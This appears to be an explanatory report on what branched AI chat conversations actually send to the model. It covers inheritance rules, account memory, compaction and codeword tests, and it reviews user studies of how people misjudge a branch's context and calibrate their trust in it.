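# What users think a branched AI conversation knows, and how wrong beliefs about it misplace trust

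## Branched conversations, mental models and calibrated trust

A branched conversation is a chat with an AI assistant that splits at an earlier message into separate paths, called branches. For example, someone deciding which of two cities to move to might describe their family once, then discuss each city in its own branch. The message where the branches split is the branch point, and the messages before it are the shared history.

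The model that answers in one branch receives only some of what the user typed elsewhere, even though the branches look on screen like parts of one conversation with one assistant. The screen often does not show which part the model received, so the user has to guess. A wrong guess can lead them to act on advice that leaves out something important, or to reject sound advice. This section explains how a chat product passes text to a model, then describes these errors using two older ideas from research on people and machines, the mental model and calibrated trust.

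### How a chat product sends context to the model

A large language model, the kind of program behind these assistants, keeps no memory of a conversation between replies. Training sets its internal numbers, called weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The model seems to remember mostly because the product resends the earlier messages. Each time the user presses "send", the product passes the model those messages, the new one, the product's own instructions and any files. The context is all the text and files that the product sends for one reply. The model produces that reply from the context and its training.

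The companies are open about this with software developers. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide to calling its Claude models from a program, describes the interface as stateless by default, so a developer must send the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, likewise calls each request "independent and stateless". Anthropic adds that the earlier assistant messages in a history need not have come from Claude, because a developer can write them. The model continues from whatever transcript it receives, whether or not the exchange took place.

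OpenAI and Anthropic will also store a conversation so that the developer does not have to resend it. Anthropic's version, still in beta, expires five minutes after the last request. With storage, the company supplies the earlier text to the model instead of the developer, but little else changes. OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input when a developer links a new request to a stored chain of replies.

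The context window is the most a model can take in at once, and companies measure it in tokens, the word fragments into which models divide text. OpenAI counts the reply and the model's intermediate reasoning against the same limit. In February 2026 it set the window for ChatGPT's "Thinking" option at 256,000 tokens, half for input and half for output. When a conversation outgrows the window, the product has to drop older messages or replace them with a summary, a step developers call compaction.

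In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) rejects two popular beliefs about chat assistants. One is that an assistant is a diary that grows with every chat. The other is that it produces each reply in isolation and only the interface makes the conversation seem continuous. Lin rejects both because each conflates different kinds of memory. Parametric memory is what training left in the weights. Contextual memory is the current input, including the conversation so far. External memory sits outside the model, in logs, user profiles and document stores from which the product selectively adds material to the input. It includes account memory, the facts or summaries that a product stores about a user and adds to other chats. Instead of "does the model remember me?", Lin would ask where a piece of information is stored and how the product reuses it.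 For a branch, the narrower question is what the product put into the context for this one reply.

Suppose a user is planning a dinner for six, and messages 1 to 4 settle the menu. In message 5 the user mentions that one guest is allergic to nuts, and the assistant drops the walnut salad. The user then goes back and rewrites message 5 to ask for a vegetarian menu instead. In the simplest arrangement, the product now sends the model messages 1 to 4 and the new message 5. The user may still be able to read about the allergy in the old branch, but the model doesn't receive that information unless account memory supplies it. If the new menu ends with an almond cake, it is because the model never received the message about the allergy, not because it forgot.

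### How conversations come to branch

Editing an earlier message, as in the dinner example, is the least conspicuous way to make a branch, and products handle it differently. Artificial Ideas, a personal site with guides to chat assistants, compares what happens when a user clicks the pencil icon. Claude shows a notice below the text box that reads "Editing this message will create a new conversation branch" and points out the arrows for switching between branches. Once the user saves the edit, the screen shows only the new version, but the user can still reach the old one. In Gemini, Google's assistant, the edit replaces the original, which disappears from both the thread and the chat history, though the user still remembers it.

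Even within ChatGPT, the behavior has varied. *Restore edit message history in ChatGPT* (2026), a reply on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a small "1/2" toggle between versions of an edited prompt in Google Chrome, but an option to branch to a new conversation instead in Microsoft Edge.

Regenerating a reply also creates a branch. The user's message stays the same and the product generates another answer to it, so the conversation branches at the assistant's reply. ChatGPT's retry menu lets the user choose a different model for the new answer. Two alternative replies may then differ because different models wrote them, even though the conversation above them is identical.

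ChatGPT got an explicit branching command later than many of its users wanted. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list "Branch conversations on web" under September 4, 2025. According to BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got A Useful New Feature No Other Chatbot Can Match*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invited heavy users to send in requests a few weeks earlier, and one asked for a way to branch off from chats at specific points. Logged-in users of the website could hover over a message, open "More actions" and select "Branch in new chat". Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature* (2025) reports that the new thread includes all the history up to the chosen message and leaves the original conversation intact. Editing a message puts the alternative behind a toggle or an arrow, whereas this command creates a second chat that opens with the same messages as the first.

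ChatGPT had a feature similar to this command more than two years earlier. On May 24, 2023, OpenAI announced a test of shared links, which let a recipient copy someone else's conversation into their own chats and continue it. OpenAI did not call the copy a branch, but it has the same structure, except that the original and the copy belong to different people.

An interface's inheritance rule determines what earlier material a new branch receives. Copying everything above the branch point is only one possible rule. *Branching Conversations*, a product announcement from Dust, which sells AI assistants to workplaces, describes branches that start with a summary, the attachments and any tool outputs, but not the full message history.

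Some interfaces show a conversation's branches visually. A tree interface draws the messages as boxes joined by lines, and the user starts a branch by picking a box and typing beneath it. A canvas interface lets the user arrange the boxes freely on a large surface. Both show far more of the conversation's structure than a toggle does, but they do not necessarily show which messages are in the context. A box can be visible near the one the user is typing in and still be left out of what the product sends to the model.

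### Mental models

A mental model is the set of beliefs a person forms about how a machine behaves and uses to predict what it will do. Donald Norman, then a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, brought the idea into the study of how people use computers. His *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983) distinguishes four things. The target system, *t*, is the thing the person uses. The conceptual model, *C(t)*, is an accurate and complete description of that system, prepared by a designer, teacher or scientist. The user's mental model, *M(t)*, is what the person believes about the system. The fourth, *C(M(t))*, is a researcher's description of those beliefs, which may itself be wrong.

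In a branched chat, *t* includes the rule that selects the context the assistant receives. A help page that explained this rule correctly would supply *C(t)*. The user's hunch about what the assistant has received in this branch is part of *M(t)*, and an interviewer's written account of that hunch is *C(M(t))*.

Norman does not require a mental model to be technically accurate, and thinks most are not, but it has to work well enough for the person to predict what the system will do. These models are incomplete, and they decay as people forget details. People also confuse similar devices, and they keep up habits they know are unnecessary because an extra key press takes less effort than thinking. The calculator users Norman watched pressed CLEAR several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing, yet one of them balked at pressing it in the middle of a problem for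 fear of wiping more than the display. All of them were unsure exactly what the key erased. A person who opens a new branch faces much the same uncertainty about what has carried over, but the chat may hold a week's work rather than a few numbers.

*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) places most of the responsibility for the user's mental model on designers. The designer has a conception of the system, called the design model. The user works from the system image alone, which is everything about the product that a person can see or read, from the controls to the manual and the error messages, and builds a mental model by interpreting it. For example, someone who learns in Claude that editing with the pencil icon keeps the original message could reasonably but wrongly expect the same icon in Gemini to keep it too.

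AURA Lab's reference page *Mental Models* notes that researchers can only infer a mental model from what people do and say, so critics can doubt whether the term names anything precise or is just a convenient metaphor. That objection is weaker for the beliefs discussed here. The product's records could show whether the nut allergy was in the context, and a researcher can ask the user directly whether they think it was. The user's wider picture of how the assistant works is still as hard to establish as the critics say.

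A user can be wrong about what information a branch has in two ways. In a false inclusion, the user believes that the branch has information that it lacks. For example, you mention a nut allergy in one branch, then take a dessert recipe from another, assuming that the recipe takes the allergy into account. In a false exclusion, the user believes that the branch lacks information that it has. For instance, you complain to the assistant about a colleague's report, then open a branch from a later point in the conversation to get a fresh opinion of the report, unaware that the new branch includes your complaint.

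### Trust, reliance and calibration

A wrong belief about context matters when it changes what someone does with an answer. The terms used to describe this, trust and reliance, come from research on autopilots and industrial controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. Reliance is behavior, which in a chat means acting on the assistant's answer, for example by buying the ingredients on its list.

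Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic system and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because the effort outweighs the benefit. Someone with a deadline in ten minutes may send off an assistant's draft that they do not much trust. So how much users say they trust a branch is weak evidence of what they will do with its answers. A belief about what the branch has received comes at the start of the chain, and its influence can fade at several later steps.

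Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the automation's actual capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and it can lead to misuse, or over-reliance. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. When trust falls short of the system's capabilities, they call it distrust, which can lead to disuse, or under-reliance. Their example is a group of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

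Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the assistant is in the case at hand, so misplaced trust includes too little trust as well as too much. Too little trust is easy to overlook because warnings about AI assistants are usually about trusting them too much. An interface that made people suspicious of every branch would not solve the problem.

The words "in the case at hand" matter a good deal when a conversation has branches. Lee and See describe two further ways trust can be a poor fit for a system. Trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It has low specificity when a person trusts or distrusts a system as a whole, without distinguishing among its functions and modes. Users can easily make both mistakes in a branched conversation, because the model may be the same in every branch, with the same name and fluent manner,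 while its reliability on a particular question changes with what the product has sent it. In the dinner example, the assistant gives equally good cooking advice in both branches, but in the second it is a worse guide to what that one guest can eat, and its tone may not show this.

The kind of false belief also doesn't determine whether a user relies on the branch too much or too little. The cook who wrongly assumes that the allergy information carried over relies too much on the recipe. The person who wanted a fresh opinion of the report made the opposite mistake, a false exclusion, by assuming that their complaint had not carried over. They also rely too much on the answer, because the complaint may have influenced it. But a false exclusion can also cause under-reliance, as when a user discards a correct budget because they wrongly think the branch never had the figures.

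## Working out what a branch can see

Before calling a user's belief about a branch false, a researcher has to find out what the model received. The best evidence is the request that the product sent, and a team that runs its own product can log every request. An outsider has to reconstruct the request by working out which messages are on the current path, finding the inheritance rule, listing what else the product adds, and checking whether compaction has removed anything. A test with a planted codeword can then confirm the reconstruction or expose a mistake.

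The dinner example, slightly changed, covers all of this. In message 1 the user asks for help with a dinner for six, and in message 2 the assistant suggests a menu that includes a walnut salad. In message 3 the user mentions that one guest is allergic to nuts. In message 4 the assistant gives a new menu with a tomato salad instead, without saying why. In message 5 the user says two more people are coming, making eight, and in message 6 the assistant lengthens the shopping list. The user then goes back to message 4, opens a branch there and asks for a dessert. The allergy comes before the branch point, and the change to eight guests comes after it, in the original branch.

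### The path from the first message

Software that supports branching can store the conversation as a tree. In ChatJS, a toolkit for building chat apps, every message stores the ID of its parent, the message it follows. Editing a message or regenerating a reply adds a sibling, another message with the same parent. The screen shows a single path through the tree, from the first message to the last one on that branch, with arrows wherever a message has siblings.

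Suppose the user has just sent the dessert question. The program starts there and follows the parent links back through message 4 until it reaches message 1, the root, which has no parent. It then reverses the list and sends messages 1 to 4 followed by the dessert question. It leaves out messages 5 and 6 because no chain of parent links leads to them from the dessert question. In symbols, if *p(m)* is the parent of message *m*, then path(*m*) is path(*p(m)*) with *m* added at the end, and the path of the root is the root alone.

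A program can also walk down from the root, as tianpan.co's *The Conversation Tree Your Server Stored As A Log* recommends. A message has only one parent but may have several children, so on the way down the server needs a record of which child is active at each fork. If that record is out of date, the walk ends in the wrong branch.

Hemanth and Saha (2026) describe a more general scheme in *Conversation Tree Architecture*. Each node of their tree is a stretch of conversation with its own context, and a function determines what a new node receives from its parent. They leave the choice of function open, so a designer has to decide which messages are relevant to the new topic, whether to pass them on word for word or shortened, and how much is too much. The simplest choice is to pass on every message up to the branch point, word for word.

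### Edits stored in a flat log

A server may instead keep the messages in a log and add each new one to the end. That suits auditing and analytics, but the engineering blog tianpan.co describes what goes wrong when the same log supplies the context. A user edits "fifteen" to "fifty", and the screen shows a clean conversation with the new number, but the server stores the edit as another entry in the log. The code that builds the context reads the log from top to bottom and sends the original message, the reply to it, the edited message and the new question, so the model answers using fifteen.

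Regenerated replies cause the same trouble, because the model receives both the discarded reply and its replacement and may build on the wrong one. If the user goes back several turns and starts again, the log still contains the abandoned turns, so the model receives those too. Even when the answers are correct, the operator pays to process the old text with every request.

In the dinner plan, a flat log would send messages 1 to 6 and then the dessert question. The recipe might well serve eight, and the user would have no reason to complain. The fault does harm when old and new text conflict. If one guest cancels and the user edits message 5 to say seven, the model receives both numbers, but the user sees only the seven and believes the model no longer receives the eight. That belief is a false exclusion. tianpan.co argues that a less fluent model would produce gibberish from such a context,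 so someone would find the bug within a week, whereas a strong model gives a sensible answer to the wrong question.

The post names no product and gives no figures, so it explains how the fault arises but not how common it is. Anthropic documents a similar fault in Claude Code, its coding agent. If a user resumes the same saved conversation in two terminal windows without forking it, messages from both windows interleave in a single transcript.

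### Inheritance rules

Even with a correct tree, a designer has to choose how much of it a new branch receives. In *Improve “Branch in New Chat” Context Handling*, ChatGPT user aliexe asked OpenAI to offer four options: the full conversation, the conversation up to the selected message, a minimal context written by AI, or the selected message alone. The table shows what the dessert branch, which starts from message 4, would receive under each option, leaving account memory aside for now.

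| Branch and inheritance rule | Six guests (message 1) | Nut allergy (message 3) | Eight guests (message 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original branch | In context | In context | In context |
| Dessert branch, history up to the branch point | In context | In context | Missing |
| Dessert branch, whole conversation | In context | In context | In context |
| Dessert branch, selected message only | Missing | Missing | Missing |
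| Dessert branch, summary | Depends on the summary | Depends on the summary | Depends on the summary and on whether it covers message 5 |

If the branch receives the history up to the branch point, the assistant can avoid nuts but will suggest a dessert for six. A user who assumes that the new guest count carried over has made a false inclusion and will be two portions short. If the branch receives only message 4, the assistant has a menu with a tomato salad and no mention of an allergy, so it may well suggest an almond cake.

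A summary is harder to judge because its contents depend on what the summarizing model kept. In Dust, the user starts a branch from the conversation menu rather than from a particular message, so the summary presumably covers everything said so far, including the two extra guests. Dust presents this as a way to pass on results without the trial and error that led to them. Such a summary could omit an allergy that the user mentioned once in passing. Hemanth and Saha's prototype avoids this problem because the user can only pass on the parent's full context or start with an empty one.

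When someone branches from the latest message, copying the whole conversation gives the same result as copying the history up to the branch point, because nothing comes after that message. To tell these rules apart, a tester has to branch from an earlier message. A copy contains only what existed when the user opened the branch. For example, if the two extra guests cancel the next day and the user mentions this in the original branch, a dessert branch that began as a copy of the whole conversation will still have the guest count as eight.

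### What current products do

Some smaller companies state what a branch includes more explicitly than the makers of the best-known assistants do. According to *Forking chats to explore ideas*, a help page for the AI chat product Juma, a forked chat includes everything up to the chosen message and nothing after it.

Journalists give the plainest descriptions of ChatGPT's "Branch in new chat". TechRadar's *ChatGPT has added a great new feature* gives the same account as Ars Technica. If they are right, the dessert branch would have the allergy and the old guest count. BGR found that a horizontal line marks where the copied messages end and that the new chat's title starts with "Branch".

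aliexe had a different impression, listing "full conversation context" as the current behavior and complaining that a new branch felt as heavy as the original chat. The forum reply passed the suggestion on to the team without confirming or correcting this. One explanation would reconcile the accounts: if aliexe branched near the end of long chats, almost the whole conversation would have carried over under either rule.

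Users can't tell from Claude's editing notice what the model will receive. Artificial Ideas' *What the Edit Button Actually Does in ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) quotes a Medium writer, Manish Bansilal Choudhary, who reports that Claude works only from the branch the user is currently on. This is probably right, and it matches what following the parent links would produce. But the evidence is weak, because an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, drafted the guide, and the guide cites no Anthropic documentation on the point.

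Users have less to work out in Gemini, because editing a message overwrites the old one. This behavior was a couple of weeks old when Artificial Ideas checked it in May 2026. Before the change, the pencil icon copied the old prompt into the input box and left the original exchange in place. According to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, users can regenerate only the most recent reply and can switch between its versions with arrows. Google does not explain there which version is included in the context for the next message.

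In March 2026 the news site Android Authority described a "Branch in new chat" option that Google had not yet released in the Gemini app. The option would open a new conversation, labelled "Branch:", from a chosen reply. The site called the chosen point the new chat's "starting context", which could mean everything up to that reply or the reply alone.

Anthropic's documentation is much fuller for Claude Code, which runs in a terminal and works on the files of a software project. The command `/branch` copies the conversation so far and moves the user into the copy, which then develops separately. Anthropic states that the original stays unchanged on disk. Users can also make a copy when resuming a saved conversation by adding the option `--fork-session`. Since version 2.1.232, Claude can by default create a branch that the user didn't open, by handing a side task to a "fork", a helper that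 inherits the full conversation instead of starting fresh.

Forking copies the conversation but not the project files. Anthropic explains that when a user switches to a different version of the code, Claude sees the new files but the conversation history stays the same. The company suggests separate directories for parallel work. If two forks share a directory, Claude can change a file in one fork and later read the changed file in the other, where no message mentions the change.

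### Memory, instructions and project files

Account memory can also carry information between branches that share no messages. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of facts, most of them saved because the user had asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a much broader system in June 2026. A background process reads many of the user's chats, combines what it finds into an up-to-date picture and supplies relevant parts to new conversations. It also revises details as time passes, so a trip planned for July becomes one that took place in July. OpenAI wants a user who mentions being vegetarian once to get vegetarian suggestions from then on.

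Besides past chats, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail as sources ChatGPT can draw on. ChatGPT searches the user's history for context only when it is likely to help, so the same fact may appear in one answer and not in the next, even if the settings haven't changed.

OpenAI does not mention branches in that article. A chat made with "Branch in new chat" is a separate conversation, so the original presumably counts as one of the user's past chats. If so, memory could bring the news that eight people are coming into the dessert branch, even though the branch does not inherit message 5. It is less clear whether memory also draws on old versions of edited messages, which the user can reach only through the edit arrows.

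Claude has two routes of this kind. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a search of past chats, which is available on paid plans and appears in the conversation as a tool call. Claude also saves facts by topic while the user is chatting. Anthropic's *Release notes* date this version of memory to July 10, 2026, when it replaced a daily summary. Under the old system, a changed guest count might have taken a day to reach other chats, including branches, but now it can be available in the next conversation.

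The allergy matters more than the guest count but is less likely to cross between branches this way. Anthropic keeps health topics out of Claude's memory unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive subjects. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to save health details unless the user asks. It is uncertain how either policy applies to the dinner, because the allergy is a guest's and not the user's. The allergy is also a dietary constraint, a kind of information OpenAI wants memory to carry forward.

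Projects, which group related chats and files, limit some of this sharing. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project and limits its chat search to that project. ChatGPT's project-only memory setting lets chats reference other conversations in the same project but none outside it. Neither separates two branches inside one project. If the user keeps the dinner in its own project, the original branch and the dessert branch may still share that project's memory, and the model may use any guest list the user uploads there in both.

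Custom instructions are guidance that the user writes once for use across chats. If the user had mentioned in them that a regular guest cannot eat nuts, the dessert branch's context could include the allergy even under the "selected message only" rule.

Users can check part of what a branch can see. ChatGPT has a memory summary page and may list sources below a reply, but OpenAI warns that the summary can leave out details and that the sources may not show everything that shaped the answer. Deleting the original chat doesn't guarantee that its information is gone, because a memory saved from it can remain.

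### Compaction and truncation

Long conversations lose material as they grow. Anthropic says that since November 24, 2025, Claude has summarized the earlier messages when a chat approaches its context limit. Claude Code does the same. According to Anthropic, when a user resumes a conversation after this compaction, the model continues with the latest summary, any messages the compaction left alone and every message since, but not the messages that were summarized.

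Shared history is particularly likely to be summarized or dropped, because it is the oldest part of every branch. Suppose the user discusses wine, seating and music in the original branch for another two hundred messages, while the dessert branch stays short. The product may now summarize messages 1 to 4 in the original branch but still send them word for word in the dessert branch. The two branches would look identical on screen through message 4, but only the dessert branch would be sure to include the allergy. If the product used truncation, which drops the oldest messages without summarizing them, the original branch would lose the allergy.

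This follows from how compaction works, though nobody appears to have measured how often it happens in branched chats. A tester should therefore record the length of each branch along with the inheritance rule. Claude Code makes this easier than most products do. It marks where compaction happened with a row reading "Conversation compacted", and the `/context` command shows what is using the context window.

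### From the context to the answer

A piece of information can be on the user's screen, in the model's context, or used in the model's reply, and each of these can be true without the others. After compaction, the user may still be able to scroll up to the message about the allergy even though the model no longer receives it. Account memory and custom instructions are in the context but don't appear among the messages. A model can also have the allergy in its context and still suggest an almond cake.

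Research on long contexts gives reason to expect that last failure. Hemanth and Saha review some of it, including the "lost in the middle" finding by Liu and colleagues that models do markedly worse when the relevant information is far from both the beginning and the end of a long context. They also cite a study in which performance fell as the context grew, even when the model had retrieved the right information, and work by the company Chroma on what it calls "context rot". Hemanth and Saha use the term "logical context poisoning" when unrelated topics in one context make the answers worse. They have not yet measured whether their tree prevents this, but they point to an experiment with another tool, ContextBranch, in which branching shortened the context and improved the replies.

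The lost-in-the-middle result dates from 2023, and models have improved a lot since then, so the effect may not be the same size in an assistant of late 2026. It is still a good reason to test where a fact sits in the context as well as whether it is there. If the user plans a week of meals and mentions the allergy on the third day, that message will be in the middle of the context.

OpenAI's own memory evaluations also test whether the model uses information, not just whether it has it. They check whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian dishes, and whether the model gives the right answer when the passage of time has changed it. OpenAI reports that the 2026 system does better on these tests than its 2024 and 2025 versions. A failure could mean that the product never retrieved the fact, or that the model received it but didn't use it. Both are equally bad for the user,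 but a designer would fix them in different parts of the system.

### The planted-fact test

Someone who cannot read the request can still test what it contains by stating a random codeword in one path and asking for it in another. gwpl, in *Claude Code CLI*, published a script that does this for forked Claude Code sessions. The script makes up a codeword from "zebra" and a random four-digit number, states it in the original conversation and opens three forks, A, B and C. It then asks for the codeword in each fork without repeating it. A model that knew the pattern would have a 1 in 9,000 chance of guessing the number. gwpl also explains why it isn't enough to tell a fork "you are A" and then ask it what it is. The right answer proves only that the fork has its own messages.

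gwpl's script next checks whether the forks are isolated from one another, but this check is weaker. It asks in fork A what label "Branch B" received and offers "unknown" as a possible answer. The question nearly gives the label away, and the script allows for a model inferring it from the naming pattern. The answer "unknown" is also weak evidence, since the prompt suggested it. A separate random codeword in each fork would be a better check.

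A tester could plant three codewords in the dinner plan. The first goes next to the allergy in message 3, the second next to the guest count in message 5, and the third in the original branch after the dessert branch is created. If the model can produce only the allergy codeword in the dessert branch, the branch received the history up to the branch point. If it can also produce the guest-count codeword, the product probably copied the whole conversation. If it can produce the third codeword as well, something still connects the branches, perhaps a flat log or account memory, because a copy made when the branch was created could not include that codeword.

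Memory is the most likely cause of a false positive, in which the codeword appears although the branch did not inherit it. The risk has grown as memory has improved. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal* quotes OpenAI's January 2026 release note saying that ChatGPT can now more reliably find specific details from past chats when a user asks for them. A planted-fact test is such a request. The wording of the test can add to the risk, since gwpl's prompt tells the model to "remember" the codeword, which in ChatGPT is a cue to save a memory. A tester can guard against this by avoiding the word, turning memory off and asking the same question in a new, unrelated chat. If the codeword appears there too, it did not come through the branch.

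In a false negative, the branch has the codeword but the model does not produce it. The model may miss it in a long context, or may decline to repeat a codeword that the prompt calls secret, as gwpl's does. The tester can check for this by asking for the codeword in the path that contains it. If the model fails there too, its failure in the other branch does not show whether that branch inherited the codeword. The tester should open a new branch for each question, because a reply that repeats the codeword adds it to the context. Repeating the test several times also helps, because a model can answer the same question differently.

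A successful test shows that the codeword was in the context, but not that the model would use the allergy unprompted, which is harder than repeating a word on request. Testing that requires asking for a dessert and checking the recipe for nuts. A single safe recipe is weak evidence, because many desserts contain no nuts. A better method is to run the same request many times, with and without the allergy in the shared history, and compare how often nuts appear.

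## What studies of branching interfaces found about users' understanding

Hardly any studies have compared what users think a branch received with what it actually received. The closest evidence comes from CanvasConvo, a prototype chat interface with branches that 24 people used for five days. Several of them were unsure what a branch had carried over, which sometimes lowered their confidence in the system even though its branches worked correctly. This finding comes from interviews rather than a test. Most other studies of branching interfaces measured things like effort, preference or the quality of the answers.

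### How people managed without branches

A formative study of eight expert users of AI assistants guided the design of CanvasConvo. These users were already making branches of a kind by hand. One, F4, kept 15 to 20 ChatGPT tabs open at a time, each for a different line of exploration. Another, F2, typed "BRANCH:" into the chat to mark where a new line began. Others copied text between chats or kept notes in separate documents.

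These workarounds give the model quite different contexts. F4's new tab started without the earlier messages, so F4 had to paste in whatever the new chat needed, apart from anything account memory supplied. F2's marker removed nothing from the context, so the model still received the line of conversation F2 had just left. The researchers call the marker fragile because F2 had to remember the distinction unaided. If F2 also expected the assistant to disregard what came before the marker, that belief would be a false exclusion.

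Copying by hand is tedious, but people who do it know roughly what the new chat contains because they put it there. When a branch copies for them, they have to find out what it copied some other way.

The 24 people in the later field study described similar habits in a questionnaire they answered before seeing CanvasConvo. P15 asked one chat for a plan, opened a new chat for each task, and kept notes outside the assistant "to avoid unnecessary context". P2 let a single thread fill up with unnecessary paths and had to start again. P23 complained of having no true undo or branching feature. ChatGPT and Claude create a branch when a user edits an earlier message, so P23 either used a different product or had not noticed. One of the six participants in *Mixed-Initiative Context* (2026) did not know that chat assistants could branch.

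Many people may rarely use the edit button. In *Mutable Transcripts*, Barry and Hines (2026) asked 17 people, most of them researchers or software developers, how they usually correct something they have told a chatbot. Sixteen said they send a follow-up message, and only six said they edit the original. People who always send follow-ups never create a branch by editing, so they have little chance to learn what information a branch receives.

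### The CanvasConvo field study

CanvasConvo shows the same conversation in two linked views, an ordinary chat and a canvas. On the canvas, the main thread runs in a line and each branch has its own zone with a label and an automatic summary. A user can branch from any message. The new branch copies the history up to that point and continues as a separate thread.

The researchers recruited participants through institutional mailing lists and word of mouth, and paid them €20 each. They were 21 to 54 years old, and many were students, researchers or software engineers. Four rated themselves experts in AI assistants, 17 very familiar with them and three moderately familiar.

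Participants watched a tutorial video and then did a guided task. They picked a topic such as a learning plan or a weekly routine, drafted it with the assistant, refined it, and tried alternatives that changed the difficulty, constraints or style. The instructions encouraged them to make several branches and use the canvas to understand the conversation's structure. For the rest of the five days, they used CanvasConvo for their own work. The study ended with a questionnaire and an interview.

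CanvasConvo logged 165 conversations and 1,225 messages. Participants created 79 branches, about three each, and some of these would have come from the guided task. Fifteen were sub-branches, split off from another branch. The system also logged 93 branch openings, but the researchers caution that it did not separate opening a branch just after creating it from returning to an old one. If each new branch accounted for one opening, only 14 were return visits. That would limit what the study could find out about understanding, because users can usually remember where a branch began when they have just created it, but have to work it out when they come back two days later.

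Participants also varied in how much they used the canvas. Chat made up 47% of logged interactions and the canvas 28%. P19 never adopted the canvas and scrolled up through the chat out of habit.

### Uncertainty about what a branch contained

In the interview, P23 said, "I didn't know what the branch knows and what it doesn't know." The participant table lists P23 as a 54-year-old generative AI researcher who used AI assistants several times a day and rated themselves an expert, so lack of experience with AI is a poor explanation for this uncertainty. The product's designers decide what a branch inherits, and general knowledge about language models doesn't reveal which rule they chose. An expert may even have more reason to wonder, because they can think of more rules the designers might have used.

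The researchers report that P23 had no trouble creating branches and was unsure only about what context the branches inherited. P23 said that the system had helped them see how to approach the task and that people with bigger projects would benefit the most. But the researchers name P23 and P19 as participants who kept to the habits of ordinary chat, so P23 may have seen less of the canvas than others did.

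The interface offered several clues about context. Badges in the chat marked the branch points, pointing at a message on the canvas highlighted its path, and a side panel listed uploaded files, system instructions and the goals that CanvasConvo had inferred. But users could work out from a highlighted path what the model had received only if they already knew that a branch copies everything up to the branch point and nothing after it. The panel could also raise new doubts, such as whether a file uploaded in one branch was available in the others. The researchers conclude that drawing the paths is not enough if it remains unclear how their contexts are related. The tutorial did not resolve this for P23 either, although it was a short introduction to the whole system and may not have spent long on what branches inherit.

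According to the study, several participants, including P23, were uncertain exactly what a branch preserved, and this occasionally reduced their confidence in the system although branching was operating correctly. The only error of trust the study observed was therefore too little trust, which Lee and See call distrust. Distrust is an attitude, and the study describes no one who discarded a sound answer or repeated work because of it, so its effect on reliance is unknown.

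A user who knows they are unsure, as P23 did, can restate the important facts or ask the assistant what information it has. The cook who assumes that the allergy carried over has no reason to do either, or to bring it up in an interview. Interviews are therefore much better at finding doubt than at finding confident mistakes, and some CanvasConvo users may have trusted a branch too much without the researchers or the users themselves noticing.

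Several participants did work where this mistake would have been easy to make. P7 used one branch for materials and another for logistics, the guest list and to-do items. Under CanvasConvo's rule, if the guest list grew in the second branch, the new number would not reach the first. P6 worked on a diet plan in one branch while working on an exercise routine in another. A decision in the exercise branch to train before breakfast would not have reached the diet plan. Nothing suggests that P7 or P6 made this mistake, but the study did not test for it.

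The researchers also report that participants saw branches as independent spaces. Branches are independent after they split, but they share the conversation from before the split. A user who took "independent" to mean "fresh" would wrongly assume that a new branch lacks that earlier conversation, much like the interviewees in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) who thought an assistant's memory ended with each dialogue.

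Other behavior suggests that some participants knew the branches didn't share everything. They wrote reusable prompts to summarize the results of one branch and carry them into another. Only five people created any prompt templates, however, so this is weak evidence of what the rest believed.

### High ratings alongside poor understanding

CanvasConvo averaged 78.9 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on ease of use, against a usual benchmark of 68. The comparison is loose because individual scores normally go up in steps of 2.5, and the reported range of 56.7 to 94.4 does not fit those steps. On the researchers' own questions, 83% of participants felt in control of the conversation and its outcomes, 91% said the system helped them keep track of ideas, and 96% found it easy to revisit earlier parts.

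Researchers can't check the answers to any of these questions against the context. A user can feel in control because the assistant does what they ask, and still be wrong about what was in its context. If they wrongly believe a branch includes some fact, the assistant still replies fluently, so they may not notice the fact is missing until much later, if at all.

The 96% figure is about finding messages again. Branchat, a tree-structured interface that Li, Qin and Lee presented in 2026, also aims to help users return faster to earlier parts of a long conversation. But users can find a message without knowing which branches include it. In the dinner plan, a user might find the change to eight guests within seconds and still not realize that the dessert branch never received it.

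CanvasConvo advises reading the ratings alongside the interviews. Its discussion is less cautious, crediting branching with making the model's context "visible and controllable". Many participants may have felt that way, but the claim is hard to reconcile with several of them not knowing what that context was.

A study of a different tool did not involve branches, but it compared people's ratings of their own understanding with their quiz scores. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, gave 61 people without an AI background one of two interactive lessons on how language models produce text. They then answered 13 multiple-choice questions and rated how well they could explain each of nine topics. Three questions covered what is and is not in the context window, including the fact that the application, not the model, assembles it.

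The group that used PatchLens, the researchers' own tool, rated its understanding slightly higher than the other group did (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5) but answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 67%). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Across people, those who rated themselves higher tended to have higher total scores, with correlations of 0.44 in one group and 0.52 in the other. However, 15 of the 61 people gave themselves the same rating on every topic, and the study could not establish that self-ratings show which topics a person has understood. A designer who wants to know whether users understand inheritance needs a measure that does show this.

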